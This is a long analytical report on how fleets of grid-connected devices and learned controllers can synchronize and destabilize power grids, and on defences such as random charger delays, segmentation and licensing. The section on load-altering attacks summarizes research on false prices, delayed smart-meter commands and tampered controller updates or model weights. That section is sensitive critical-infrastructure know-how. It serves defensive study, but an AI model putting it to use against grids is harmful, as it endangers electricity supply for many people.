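Different hardware did not prevent the loss of load in Virginia. NERC found large central battery systems, small ones in individual server racks, and diesel generators with flywheels, with controls from numerous vendors. This variety affected how quickly the load returned after a single dip. But owners could apply the same counting rule to both large and small battery systems, and that rule accounted for most of the loss. A commentary in POWER blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs from one campus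 to the next. In Germany, the common element was a technical rule that applied to every manufacturer.

The number of vendors matters most when the fault is in something each vendor makes separately. Suppose one company controls 10 GW of batteries and has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing an update that shuts them all down. Dividing the batteries equally among four such companies raises the chance of at least one bad update to 3.9 per cent a year, but a single failure removes only 2.5 GW, which the European reserve could cover. The chance of losing 5 GW or more in the same year falls to about 0.06 per cent, and even then the shutdowns would probably happen at different times. But if all four companies depend on the same forecasting service or cloud provider, a failure there could still affect the full 10 GW.

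None of the building studies described earlier mixed controllers from different developers, so they can't show which of these situations is more realistic. Comparing vendors' market shares wouldn't answer the question either, because competing products may contain the same forecast or pretrained model. The most direct test would be to test controllers from several vendors on the same unusual day, such as a failed solar forecast during a cold spell, and record whether their errors in power had the same sign at the same time.

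## How an attacker could use the shared response

If controllers can accidentally err together, an attacker could also make them act together. A *load-altering attack* tries to disturb the grid by changing the consumption of many devices. An attacker could take over the devices, falsify a signal that they rely on, or tamper with a model or software update that they share.

To command devices directly, an attacker must first break into each one or into the company that controls them. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists weaknesses in commercial appliances and chargers, including poor authentication and a lack of security updates for products that may run for more than ten years.

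An attacker who falsifies a signal doesn't need to control the devices. A thermostat that cools more when power is cheap will also do so when the low price is false. The thermostat is working as designed, so an inspection would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker's influence is also limited, because a full battery can't charge and a thermostat won't cool a room that is already cold.

In the main published studies, the devices under attack follow fixed formulas, bid in a market by set rules, or carry out commands, rather than using learned controllers.

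### False and outdated prices

Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, studied a market in which the operator corrects the price after each period:

new price = old price − 2η / (S + R) × (supply − demand)

Here S is how much supply rises, and R is how much demand falls, when the price goes up by one dollar. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With true prices, each round multiplies the gap between supply and demand by 1 − 2η, so the gap shrinks.

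False prices can change how strongly consumers respond, while the operator still applies a correction designed for the normal response. If S and R are equal and η is 0.8, the multiplier is normally −0.6. If false prices double demand's response, each correction has 1.5 times the intended effect. The multiplier becomes 1 − 1.6 × 1.5 = −1.4, and the gap grows.

An attacker who multiplies every price by the same factor can destabilise this market only if that factor is below one. In the demand formula that Tan and colleagues use for their examples, falsely low prices raise consumption, so the same percentage response amounts to more megawatts. Outdated prices are dangerous only if they reach more than half of consumers. Below that share, the response to current prices outweighs the delayed response, however old the outdated prices are.

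Crossing these limits makes instability possible but not certain. In simulations of a local network with 1,405 consumers, the attacks could overload lines and transformers. Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano object in *Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (2014) that an attacker who can falsify prices has no reason to only scale or delay them. Staying within the limits therefore doesn't guarantee safety against other kinds of false prices.

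Like the theory of Roozbehani and colleagues, this model leaves out the effect of room temperature on demand. *Web-Based Platform for Evaluation of Resilient and Transactive Smart-Grids* (Neema, Vardhan and colleagues, 2022) included this effect in a simulation of 109 homes and businesses on one feeder. The buildings' cooling systems responded to prices from a local market, much like the air conditioners that Nazir and Hiskens studied. A simulated attacker who had compromised only a fifth of the bidders could still manipulate the market to make the cooling systems run at the same time and create a peak in demand. A single feeder is too small to show what would happen to a national grid.

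Learned controllers that respond to prices would presumably be vulnerable too. Han and colleagues simulated learned battery controllers at 2.5 kW per home. At that power, a false price that started a million batteries charging at once could raise demand by as much as 2.5 GW. This is an upper limit inferred from a simulation with true prices, and batteries with different settings would respond less uniformly.

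### Delayed commands in German smart metering

An attacker can cause harm by delaying a genuine command. German network operators must send certain commands, such as an order to limit a car charger or a solar plant, over a secure channel through the smart meter. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) showed in a laboratory that someone on the communication path could hold back an encrypted command without reading or changing it. In three trials with a standard control protocol, the command arrived almost 48 hours late and the receiving equipment still carried it out. An order to reduce a wind farm's output, sent during a surplus, could therefore take effect during a shortage.

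Delaying one command would hardly affect the grid. Stoll and colleagues estimate that lowering the European frequency by 1 Hz would take between 6.9 and 12.1 GW, using ratios from an older study that they didn't recalculate for today's grid. They also estimate that about 1.2 million German home chargers could be in use at the same time. A command can reduce an 11 kW charger to 4.2 kW, so switching them all between those levels would change demand by about 8 GW.

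That total is within the estimated range, but an attacker would first need to intercept a suitable command for every charger. Network operators send these commands to relieve local congestion, so they would rarely send so many at once. The estimate also assumes that 80 per cent of home chargers are in use at the same time, an extreme case. Stoll and colleagues say their figures show only whether enough equipment exists, not the cost or likelihood of an attack.

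As a further safeguard, many German generators must ignore such commands once the frequency is more than about 0.2 to 0.5 Hz from nominal, and instead adjust their output to correct it. The laboratory tests used certified firmware in the smart meter's communication unit, but some other components were development versions, so the tests don't establish how every installed system would behave.

### Tampered models and updates

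Manufacturers usually stay connected to their appliances to monitor and update them. Someone who altered an update could reach every device that installed it, just as CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to millions of computers.

In a learned controller, the attacker could alter the trained weights and leave the program code unchanged. The weights contain no readable threshold to inspect, so reviewers would have to rely on tests. A tampered policy might pass those tests and misbehave only in conditions they didn't cover. Tampering with shared training data could have a similar effect without any break-in at the manufacturer. These risks are inferred from how trained models work and how companies distribute them. The studies of false prices and delayed commands did not test them.

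A digital signature can show that an update came from the manufacturer and wasn't changed on the way, but not that the manufacturer trained the model on sound data. Fixed limits outside the model, like those on the valves in Ali and colleagues' hotel system, add protection because an attacker would have to change them too, which is harder if they run on separate hardware.

### How much sudden demand Britain's grid can take

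Large coordinated changes in demand also happen without an attack. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that British demand rose by about 1 GW at half-time when England played Germany in the European football championship, and by about 1.6 GW after the final whistle. In India, demand fell by 31 GW on 5 April 2020, when the government asked people to switch off their lights. Operators coped with these changes because they expected them and had power stations ready, but an attack would probably come without warning.

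*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) simulates sudden increases in demand on a model of Britain's transmission grid with a total demand of about 40 GW. The simulations were used to find the smallest increase that would lower the frequency to each of three limits: 49.8 Hz, where normal operation ends; 49.5 Hz, the statutory limit; and 48.8 Hz, where the grid starts disconnecting customers automatically.

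| Fast-responding batteries | Increase that reaches 49.8 Hz | Increase that reaches 49.5 Hz | Increase that reaches 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 MW | 900 MW | 1,027 MW |
| 400 MW | 807 MW | 1,116 MW | 1,431 MW |
| 500 MW | 881 MW | 1,174 MW | 1,541 MW |
| 600 MW | 910 MW | 1,222 MW | 1,633 MW |

In the last column, each megawatt of batteries lets the grid withstand roughly one more megawatt of sudden demand. The benefit at 49.8 Hz is smaller because half the batteries in these runs provided a service that reaches full power only when the frequency is 0.5 Hz from nominal. The demand increase needed to reach 49.8 Hz rose to 1,027 MW when all 500 MW of batteries used a service that reaches full power at 0.2 Hz from nominal, compared with 679 MW when they all used the 0.5 Hz service.

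These thresholds are approximate. The model is based on a 2013 description of the grid, and its conventional generators all have the same inertia relative to their size. Maksud and Lakshminarayana report that Britain's operator now aims to keep at least 96 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, down from 140 in 2022. A sudden gigawatt of extra demand would initially lower the frequency by 0.26 Hz per second at 96 gigawatt-seconds, compared with 0.18 at 140, according to the swing equation. The faster of the two battery services takes a second to reach full power.

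In the simulations, the grid disconnected 5 per cent of demand when the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. The frequency then recovered to between about 49.4 and 49.9 Hz, so reaching 48.8 Hz doesn't mean a national blackout.

### The dispute over blackouts

Concern about household devices grew after *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated attacks using large numbers of hacked air conditioners and heaters. The paper concluded that such attacks could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. In one simulation, a 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator in a simplified model of western North America. In another, a 1 per cent rise in Polish demand led to 263 line failures and affected 86 per cent of demand.

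Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations left out important protections. The model of western North America had only nine connection points and did not include automatic disconnection of customers at low frequency. The Polish simulation did not represent the time that a protective relay allows before it disconnects an overloaded line. Huang and colleagues included both in a model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points:

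| Sudden change in demand | What the protections disconnected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | Nothing | The grid kept running |
| 10% rise | 5% of demand | The frequency stopped falling and no further lines overloaded |
| 30% rise | 25% of demand | Frequencies differed between regions, but generators stayed connected |
| 30% fall | 25% of generation | The frequency returned close to 60 Hz |

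The order of events explains much of the difference. After a 10 per cent rise, the low frequency causes some customers to be disconnected within a few seconds. This reduces the flow on the lines before their relays act, so a cascade never starts. A 30 per cent rise would require about 24 million air conditioners.

This is a convincing answer to the 2018 simulations because it represents protections that real grids have, but it is less convincing as a general assurance. A quarter of demand losing power would be very serious, even if the grid did not have to restart from nothing. Huang and colleagues also assume that operators have set every protective device correctly, though they acknowledge that wrong settings have contributed to real blackouts. They model only the period shortly after an attack and spread the extra demand evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* argues that an attacker who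 knows more about the grid could do more damage.

Huang and colleagues modelled the grid's own protections but not customer settings like those that disconnected data centres in Virginia. If an attack triggered similar settings, the loss of demand would add to the disturbance.

Attacks on this scale remain hypothetical. Lakshminarayana and colleagues knew of isolated attacks on chargers but none that had changed demand by several megawatts. According to Huang and colleagues, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but they did it through the control systems of three electricity companies.

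Operators can also prepare for an attack. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a later paper by the Princeton researchers behind the 2018 warning, proposes setting generators' output so that a sudden change in demand would not immediately overload any line. This works whether or not anyone detects the attack, although the safest output may not be the cheapest.

### Checking prices and commands

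Signal authentication can stop an outsider from forging a price or command, because devices reject any message without a valid digital signature. It doesn't help if the attacker has compromised the sender, and the German tests show that it doesn't stop delays.

Stoll and colleagues propose that devices also reject commands older than a set limit. The protocol that failed their laboratory test already puts the time in every command, so the equipment would only need to check it. Shorter encrypted sessions would also limit the delay but would increase data traffic. The researchers didn't test these measures in their laboratory. Checking a command's age requires an accurate clock, and Tan and colleagues stress the need to secure the time servers that many meters share.

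A plausibility check tests whether an authenticated message makes sense. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest comparing the grid operator's original request with the commands that a service company sends to its devices. If the operator asks for a 50 MW reduction and the commands add up to 500 MW, an independent system can block them. There may be no original request behind a retail price, so a false price would need a different check, such as comparing it with the published wholesale price.

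Giraldo and colleagues propose several defences for the price loop, including anomaly detection and a filter that smooths sudden changes. If the filter moves a device's working price only a quarter of the way towards each new price, a false price of $20 that lasts one period lowers the working price from the true $100 to $80. The filter also slows the response to genuine changes, and too much delay can itself destabilise a feedback loop.

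The operator can also correct prices less strongly by lowering η. In the earlier example, η was 0.8, and the gap grew when false prices doubled the response of demand. At 0.4, the multiplier under the same attack is 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, so the gap still shrinks quickly. Much lower values make the correction slow. At 0.1, the gap shrinks by only a fifth in each round, even with true prices.

### Limiting how fast a fleet can change power

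Limiting how fast demand can rise gives the grid time to respond. In the British simulations, spreading an 881 MW increase over a few seconds made the frequency drop less, and it stayed above 49.8 Hz. When a 1,541 MW increase was slowed, customers lost power after 85 seconds instead of 28. The frequency eventually settled at the same level either way, because slowing the increase doesn't change its final size.

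Britain requires car chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes, according to Lakshminarayana and colleagues. If 1.5 GW of chargers started at times spread evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by 2.5 MW per second. Operators could call on reserves and other power stations during that time.

A limit in the device's own software should still work against a false price, because a false price leaves the software intact. But an attacker who takes over the device might switch the limit off, so the limit is safer in separate hardware or in a part of the device that remote commands can't change.

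However, a single limit for every kind of response would be harmful. Britain's fast batteries are useful because they can reach full power within a second. One solution would be to limit the speed of responses to prices and remote commands, but let batteries respond quickly to the frequency they measure themselves. The German rule that generators ignore commands during large frequency deviations follows a similar principle.

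### Machine learning as a defence

*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) uses machine learning to adapt load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, so that it can interrupt an attack before serious damage occurs. The system scored 0.92 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

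A larger share of alarms could be false in practice, because real attacks are likely to be much rarer than attacks in a test. A false alarm that disconnected customers would cause some of the harm the system was meant to prevent.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a neural network that finds the source of an attack on a small test grid within 89 milliseconds. The network needs fast measurements from many places, and few real grids have enough instruments to provide them.

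### Dividing charging networks into segments

*Network segmentation* divides a company's control system into separate parts, so that someone who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) tests it on a reconstructed model of Germany's transmission grid with data on real public chargers. The 20 largest charging companies control 58 per cent of the country's 6.6 GW of public charging capacity.

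The researchers examined overloads of lines and transformers, which can occur even when a change in demand is too small to cause a dangerous frequency deviation. German operators plan for the loss of any one line or transformer, so the researchers treated one overload as acceptable. Without segmentation, an attacker who compromised two companies could cause 2 to 4 overloads, depending on demand and the weather. An attacker who compromised ten could cause 6 to 12.

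In the most difficult case, limiting each segment to 50 MW of charging capacity reduced the worst result from 12 overloads to one, even if the attacker compromised ten segments. A 100 MW limit still allowed two overloads. The 50 MW limit required 86 segments across the 20 companies. An optimised division achieved the same protection with 70 segments, but the fixed limit would be easier to regulate.

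The model's assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker knows the whole grid, 70 per cent of charger capacity is in use, and every connected car can feed power back into the grid, which many current cars can't do. Fewer segments might therefore be enough today. However, the model includes only public chargers, so it omits any additional effect from home chargers.

The 50 MW limit restricts the size of a segment, while a British proposal that Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe would have a regulator apply security rules to organisations controlling at least 300 MW. Six 50 MW segments that share a weakness could expose 300 MW to a single attack. Kuroptev and colleagues warn that charging companies may buy their main components from only a few vendors, and that segmentation works only if the segments don't share vulnerabilities. Splitting a fleet into separate networks would offer little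 protection against a tampered update that every segment installs.

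## Ways to prevent synchronized and oscillating responses

Splitting a charging network limits how many devices an attacker can reach, but it does nothing about a genuine price that reaches every device. The right protection depends on what the devices share and why they respond together, which differs across the seven cases described so far:

| Case | Shared signal | Speed | Cause | Evidence | Learned? |
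|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners in a local market | Price every five minutes | Minutes to hours | Price changes and feeder limits align the units' cycles | Simulations | No |
| Home batteries | Hourly price or fixed cheap period | Hours to a day | All prefer the same cheap hour | Simulations and a British field trial | In a few simulations |
| Building controllers | Sunshine, prices or a group target | Seconds to hours | Similar reactions, or no information about the others | Simulations | Yes |
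| Neural-network inverters | Voltage or frequency | Seconds | The combined response is too strong | Simulations and proofs | Yes |
| Backup batteries | Clock time | Every minute | Same test schedule | Measurements | No |
| Solar inverters and data centres | Frequency or voltage | Under a second to about a minute | Same threshold or counting rule | Recorded events in Virginia, estimates for Germany | No |
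| Attacks | Prices, commands or updates | Seconds to days | False or late signals, or hacked devices | Simulations and laboratory tests | No |

If devices act together because they follow the same clock, spreading them out in time is enough, since a battery's self-test doesn't have to happen at an exact second. Devices that respond at the same threshold need varied settings. A feedback loop that is too strong needs a weaker total response, which slope limits provide for inverters. If batteries would all charge in the same hour, they need either a price that anticipates their charging or a company that assigns them to different hours. Operators can protect against attacks by authenticating signals and dividing fleets into segments.

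### Random delays for car chargers

Since June 2022, new home and workplace car chargers in Britain have had to wait a random time before they start. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* set a default delay of up to 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new delay each time. The delay also applies before a charger raises or lowers its power. Owners can cancel it, and it doesn't apply while the charger is providing a response service to the grid.

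Suppose that 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each are set to start when a cheap period begins. Together they draw 700 MW:

| Time since the cheap period began | All start at once | Starts spread evenly over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 700 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 1 minute | 700 MW | 70 MW |
| 5 minutes | 700 MW | 350 MW |
| 10 minutes | 700 MW | 700 MW |

In Maksud and Lakshminarayana's simulations of Britain without fast batteries, a sudden 660 MW increase in demand was enough to lower the frequency to 49.8 Hz. When starts are randomly delayed, demand rises by only 1.2 MW per second, so power stations have time to match it. Because the random delays average out, the load after five minutes would usually be within about 2 MW of the expected 350 MW.

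After ten minutes the load is 700 MW with or without the delay. The delay protects the grid's frequency but does little for a local transformer, which still has to supply all the chargers on its street for hours. Lowering the peak would require spreading the starts over a period longer than the charging itself. If every car needed two hours and the starts were spread evenly over six, at most a third of the cars would charge at once, and the peak would be 233 MW.

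Evidence about the British delay mostly concerns compliance and use. *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance* (2025), carried out by the testing company TÜV SÜD in 2022, suggests checking a charger's delays with a runs test, which looks for patterns such as too many long delays in a row. The test examines one charger at a time, so two chargers whose random-number generators started from the same seed could both pass and still switch on together.

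*Smart Charging Process Evaluation* describes use of the delay as immature and reports that consumers are more likely to ignore it than to override it. That should help the grid, because the delay stays on when consumers ignore it. But some companies interpreted the owner's right to cancel the delay as permission to disable it permanently. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, a consultation published in December 2025, the British government proposed letting owners cancel the delay for only one charging session at a time.

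The same proposal would extend the delay to heat pumps, storage heaters and home batteries from 31 December 2027. A search in early December 2026 found no confirmation that these regulations had become law. The manufacturers' association BEAMA wants the charging delay kept to a minimum.

The government also recommends a random delay when appliances restart after a power cut. This would be voluntary at first, with a legal requirement planned for 2029. A power cut can synchronize devices, much as a long period of high prices did with the simulated air conditioners, because every house cools down while the power is off. A ten-minute delay would spread out the restarts, but most of the heat pumps would still need to run at the same time afterwards.

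### Delays in a feedback loop

Delay normally makes a feedback loop less stable, but varying the delay between devices can make it more stable. In the earlier example of 12,000 devices with a loop gain of 1.2, every device responded to the price one interval late, and an error of 1 MW grew to 6.2 MW after ten intervals. Now suppose that half the devices wait one interval longer. The error becomes

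error(next) = −0.6 × error(now) − 0.6 × error(one interval earlier)

and shrinks to about 0.03 MW after ten intervals. The two halves partly cancel each other's overshoot, which raises the highest stable gain from 1 to 2. If all the devices waited the extra interval, the limit would still be 1.

The variation in delay has to be comparable to the interval between prices. A delay of up to ten minutes could help in a market with five-minute prices, but it would hardly affect batteries that alternate between 2 and 3 a.m. from night to night.

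To avoid synchronized swings, backup batteries need only start their tests at different seconds. If 10,000 batteries run identical tests at random points in the minute, their combined one-minute swing is typically about 1 per cent of what it would be if they all tested together. Hartmann and colleagues propose offsets of this kind but haven't tested them on a fleet. They suggest that random offsets could be more versatile than the daily changes they observed in one manufacturer's battery. A daily change would help only if different batteries used different offsets.

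### Devices that respond by probability

In *mean-field control*, each device responds to the overall state of the population of devices instead of tracking every other one. In one version, each device responds with a probability that the grid operator sets.

Suppose 10,000 water heaters are running at 4 kW each and the operator needs to cut demand by 10 MW. A signal telling all the heaters to switch off would cut 40 MW. The operator can instead broadcast a probability of 25 per cent. Each running heater picks a random number between 0 and 1 and switches off if the number is below 0.25. The average reduction is 10,000 × 0.25 × 4 kW = 10 MW, with a standard deviation of only about 0.17 MW. The heaters that switch off have tanks at many different temperatures, so they are unlikely to switch back on together. In practice, heaters with nearly cold tanks would have to ignore the signal, and the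 operator would raise the probability slightly to compensate.

Broadcasting a probability could also help the faster controller of Nazir and Hiskens, whose price signal switched on a whole group of air conditioners when the plan called for half. If each air conditioner had instead switched on with a probability of one half, roughly the right number would have come on. This is an inference, because their controller used only prices.

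Mehta and Meyn stress that each device needs some information about the whole system, both to follow the operator's target and to limit the risk of synchronization. They also analyse a model that shows how randomness helps. Each oscillator can speed up or slow down its cycle, at a cost of ½Ru² for a change in speed of u. It also pays a cost for being out of step with the others, and random disturbances of strength σ affect its timing. If all the oscillators have the same natural speed, the condition for the population to stay spread out simplifies to

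R > 1 / (2σ⁴)

When the penalty for changing speed is below this critical value, the oscillators start to synchronize. Doubling the random disturbances lowers the critical value to a sixteenth. If the oscillators are instead penalized for being in step, the same calculation gives no critical value, and the population stays spread out however small the penalty for changing speed is. A developer could therefore add a penalty for synchronization to each controller's objective, although a real device would need some measurement of what the others were doing.

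These results are theoretical. The closest evidence for learned controllers is a simulation by Mai and colleagues in which some randomness in the shared policy helped keep the air conditioners from switching at the same time.

### Prices or direct dispatch

An *aggregator* is a company that controls many customers' devices and sells their combined flexibility. If 10 GW of batteries need an hour of charging at either 2 or 3 a.m., an aggregator can assign half of them to each hour. A price can't reliably split them this way when all the controllers are identical.

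An aggregator, unlike a single household, also has a reason to consider its own effect on the price. If each extra gigawatt of demand raises the price by €10 per megawatt-hour, moving 2.5 GW into one hour raises it by €25.

Flipping can still occur between aggregators. Suppose that n equal aggregators share the 10 GW and prices rise in a straight line with demand. Each night, every aggregator chooses the cheapest split for its own batteries, assuming that the others will repeat what they did the night before. If each charges d gigawatts more than half its load at 2 a.m., then

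d(next) = −(n − 1)/2 × d(now)

With two aggregators, the imbalance halves every night. With three, it flips back and forth without shrinking, and with four it grows by half each night until all the charging switches from one hour to the other every night. If the four aggregators each moved only halfway towards their new best split, the imbalance would shrink to a quarter of its size each night. Aggregators therefore solve the problem within their own fleets, but they may still need to adjust gradually or share their plans with each other.

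Simulations give some support for central control. It lowered the highest daily cost for the households in Perera and colleagues' study and worked best for the batteries in Mohammadi and colleagues' study. Neither study shows what happens when the central controller fails.

That risk will grow as the fleets grow. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) reports that aggregators have been able to trade in Britain's wholesale market since 2024. By mid-June 2026, a third of the country's metering systems used half-hourly settlement, which charges suppliers for their customers' consumption in each half-hour. This gives suppliers more reason to offer rates that vary with the wholesale price.

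The government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from consumers by 2030. A company that controlled a tenth of 12 GW could raise demand by up to 1.2 GW with one mistaken command. In Maksud and Lakshminarayana's simulations, 1.027 GW was enough to trigger automatic disconnection of customers when there were no fast batteries.

### Varied settings and models

Varied settings prevent a small change in a signal from triggering every device. Suppose that 700 MW of batteries charge whenever the price is below €50 per megawatt-hour. A fall from €50.01 to €49.99 starts them all. If their thresholds range evenly from €40 to €60, a change of €1 affects only 35 MW. The loop gain is then

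fleet power × price change per megawatt / width of the range

If each megawatt raises the price by €0.01, a 700 MW fleet with thresholds spread over a €20 range has a gain of 700 × 0.01 / 20 = 0.35. A 2 GW fleet with the same range would have a gain of 1, so a growing fleet needs a wider range to stay stable. With a wider range, some batteries must use thresholds that earn their owners less. Retraining could undo the variation if every controller learned a similar threshold from the same prices.

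Germany introduced variation among solar inverters by requiring network operators to spread the new cut-off frequencies evenly. But variation helps only if it affects what triggers the response, and different temperature settings didn't do this for the air conditioners in Nazir and Hiskens' 2018 paper. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which demand settled as long as the bid curves were not too steep, so limiting the slope may be more dependable than varying residents' settings.

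Differences between models are harder to enforce than differences between thresholds, because products from separate developers may share a forecast or training data. None of the building studies mixed controllers from several developers, so the benefit on a grid is still unmeasured.

### Training with copies of the fleet

A developer can train the controller in a simulator that includes the rest of the fleet. The simulator would run many copies of the controller and raise the price as their combined demand rises, instead of reading prices from last year's records. The controller could then learn that the cheapest hour stops being cheap when every copy shifts demand to it.

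Identical copies still need a way to make different choices. Suppose the 10 GW fleet consists of two million 5 kW batteries, all with the same information. A policy with no randomness sends every battery to the same hour. A policy that chooses between two hours with equal probability puts an average of 5 GW in each, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 MW. But developers often remove a policy's randomness after training and use only its most likely action, which would bring the flipping back. Instead of randomness, the policy could use a number unique to each battery to choose between equally good hours.

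Evidence on training controllers together is mixed. It worked for the households in Lee and colleagues' study, where the price responded to the group. It didn't prevent synchronized discharging in Salazar-Peña and colleagues' simulation or instability in Cui and colleagues' simulation.

A controller trained in a simulated fleet of 10,000 copies of itself may do badly among a million copies, or among products that respond differently. Developers could randomly vary the fleet's size and composition during training, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues varied their penalty on grid use, but their experiments didn't test varying the fleet.

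### Testing a fleet before release

A fleet-level test would measure the devices' combined response to a disturbance while the price, voltage or frequency reacts to them. The developer could repeat the test with more and more copies until the fleet became unstable, then compare the number of copies with planned sales. For a device already in production, a laboratory could measure the power of one unit and multiply it by 10,000 in a simulated grid. This would reveal a high loop gain, but it would treat the units as perfectly synchronized and miss any benefit from differences between them.

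Developers could also release an update in stages and measure the loop gain at each stage. If a tenth of the fleet has a gain of 0.12, the whole fleet should have a gain of about 1.2. Swings grow when the gain exceeds 1, so developers should stop the rollout before then. In the simplest model, the gain appears as a negative correlation between successive demand errors. Measuring it to within about 0.01 takes about 10,000 readings, or 35 days at one every five minutes. Real demand has other patterns too, so small deliberate test signals would probably give a clearer measurement.

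A staged release without such measurements could catch a faulty update but miss a problem that appears only at scale. The published tests described so far are researchers' simulations, which don't show whether companies test whole fleets privately.

### Rules for companies that control many devices

Britain is introducing a licence for *load controllers*, the companies that adjust household devices remotely. Under decisions from August 2026, the government plans to open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory a year later (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, 2026).

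One condition, the *load control check*, requires a company to consider how its instructions could affect the appliances and the wider grid, use trusted data and take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. Of the 25 organisations that commented on the draft, 14 agreed with it and six disagreed. Critics objected that the phrase "unintended or adverse consequences" was too broad and that companies often can't see the state of the network or of other companies' systems. The government kept the condition but promised clearer guidance and asked companies what checks they already use.

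Another condition requires load controllers to join the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, the technical rules for using Britain's networks. Most respondents supported this, although some objected to joining before anyone had written the requirements for load controllers. The government has left the bodies that manage the codes to choose those requirements.

These conditions matter more because the proposed appliance rules would remove the random delay when a device follows a load controller's instructions. The 100,000 chargers in the earlier example could then start within seconds of one command unless the company staggered them. The 2025 consultation proposes letting load controllers adjust the length of the delay and relies on the licence to make them do so safely.

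The government's explanation of the load control check and the code requirement includes no test of a fleet's combined behaviour. TÜV SÜD's methods test one charger and the check covers one company's instructions, so two companies could each comply and still raise demand in the same half-hour. The government also plans to exempt companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit and don't provide services to network operators or wholesale traders. Depending on its final wording, the exemption might cover software that shifts charging to the cheapest hours, which is one of the main ways devices synchronize.

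Elsewhere, Germany's 2012 ordinance on solar inverters and NERC's May 2026 alert on data centres address combined behaviour in particular cases, but neither requires a developer to test how a fleet of controllers behaves before releasing it. Britain's code bodies could still include such a test when they draft the requirements for load controllers.
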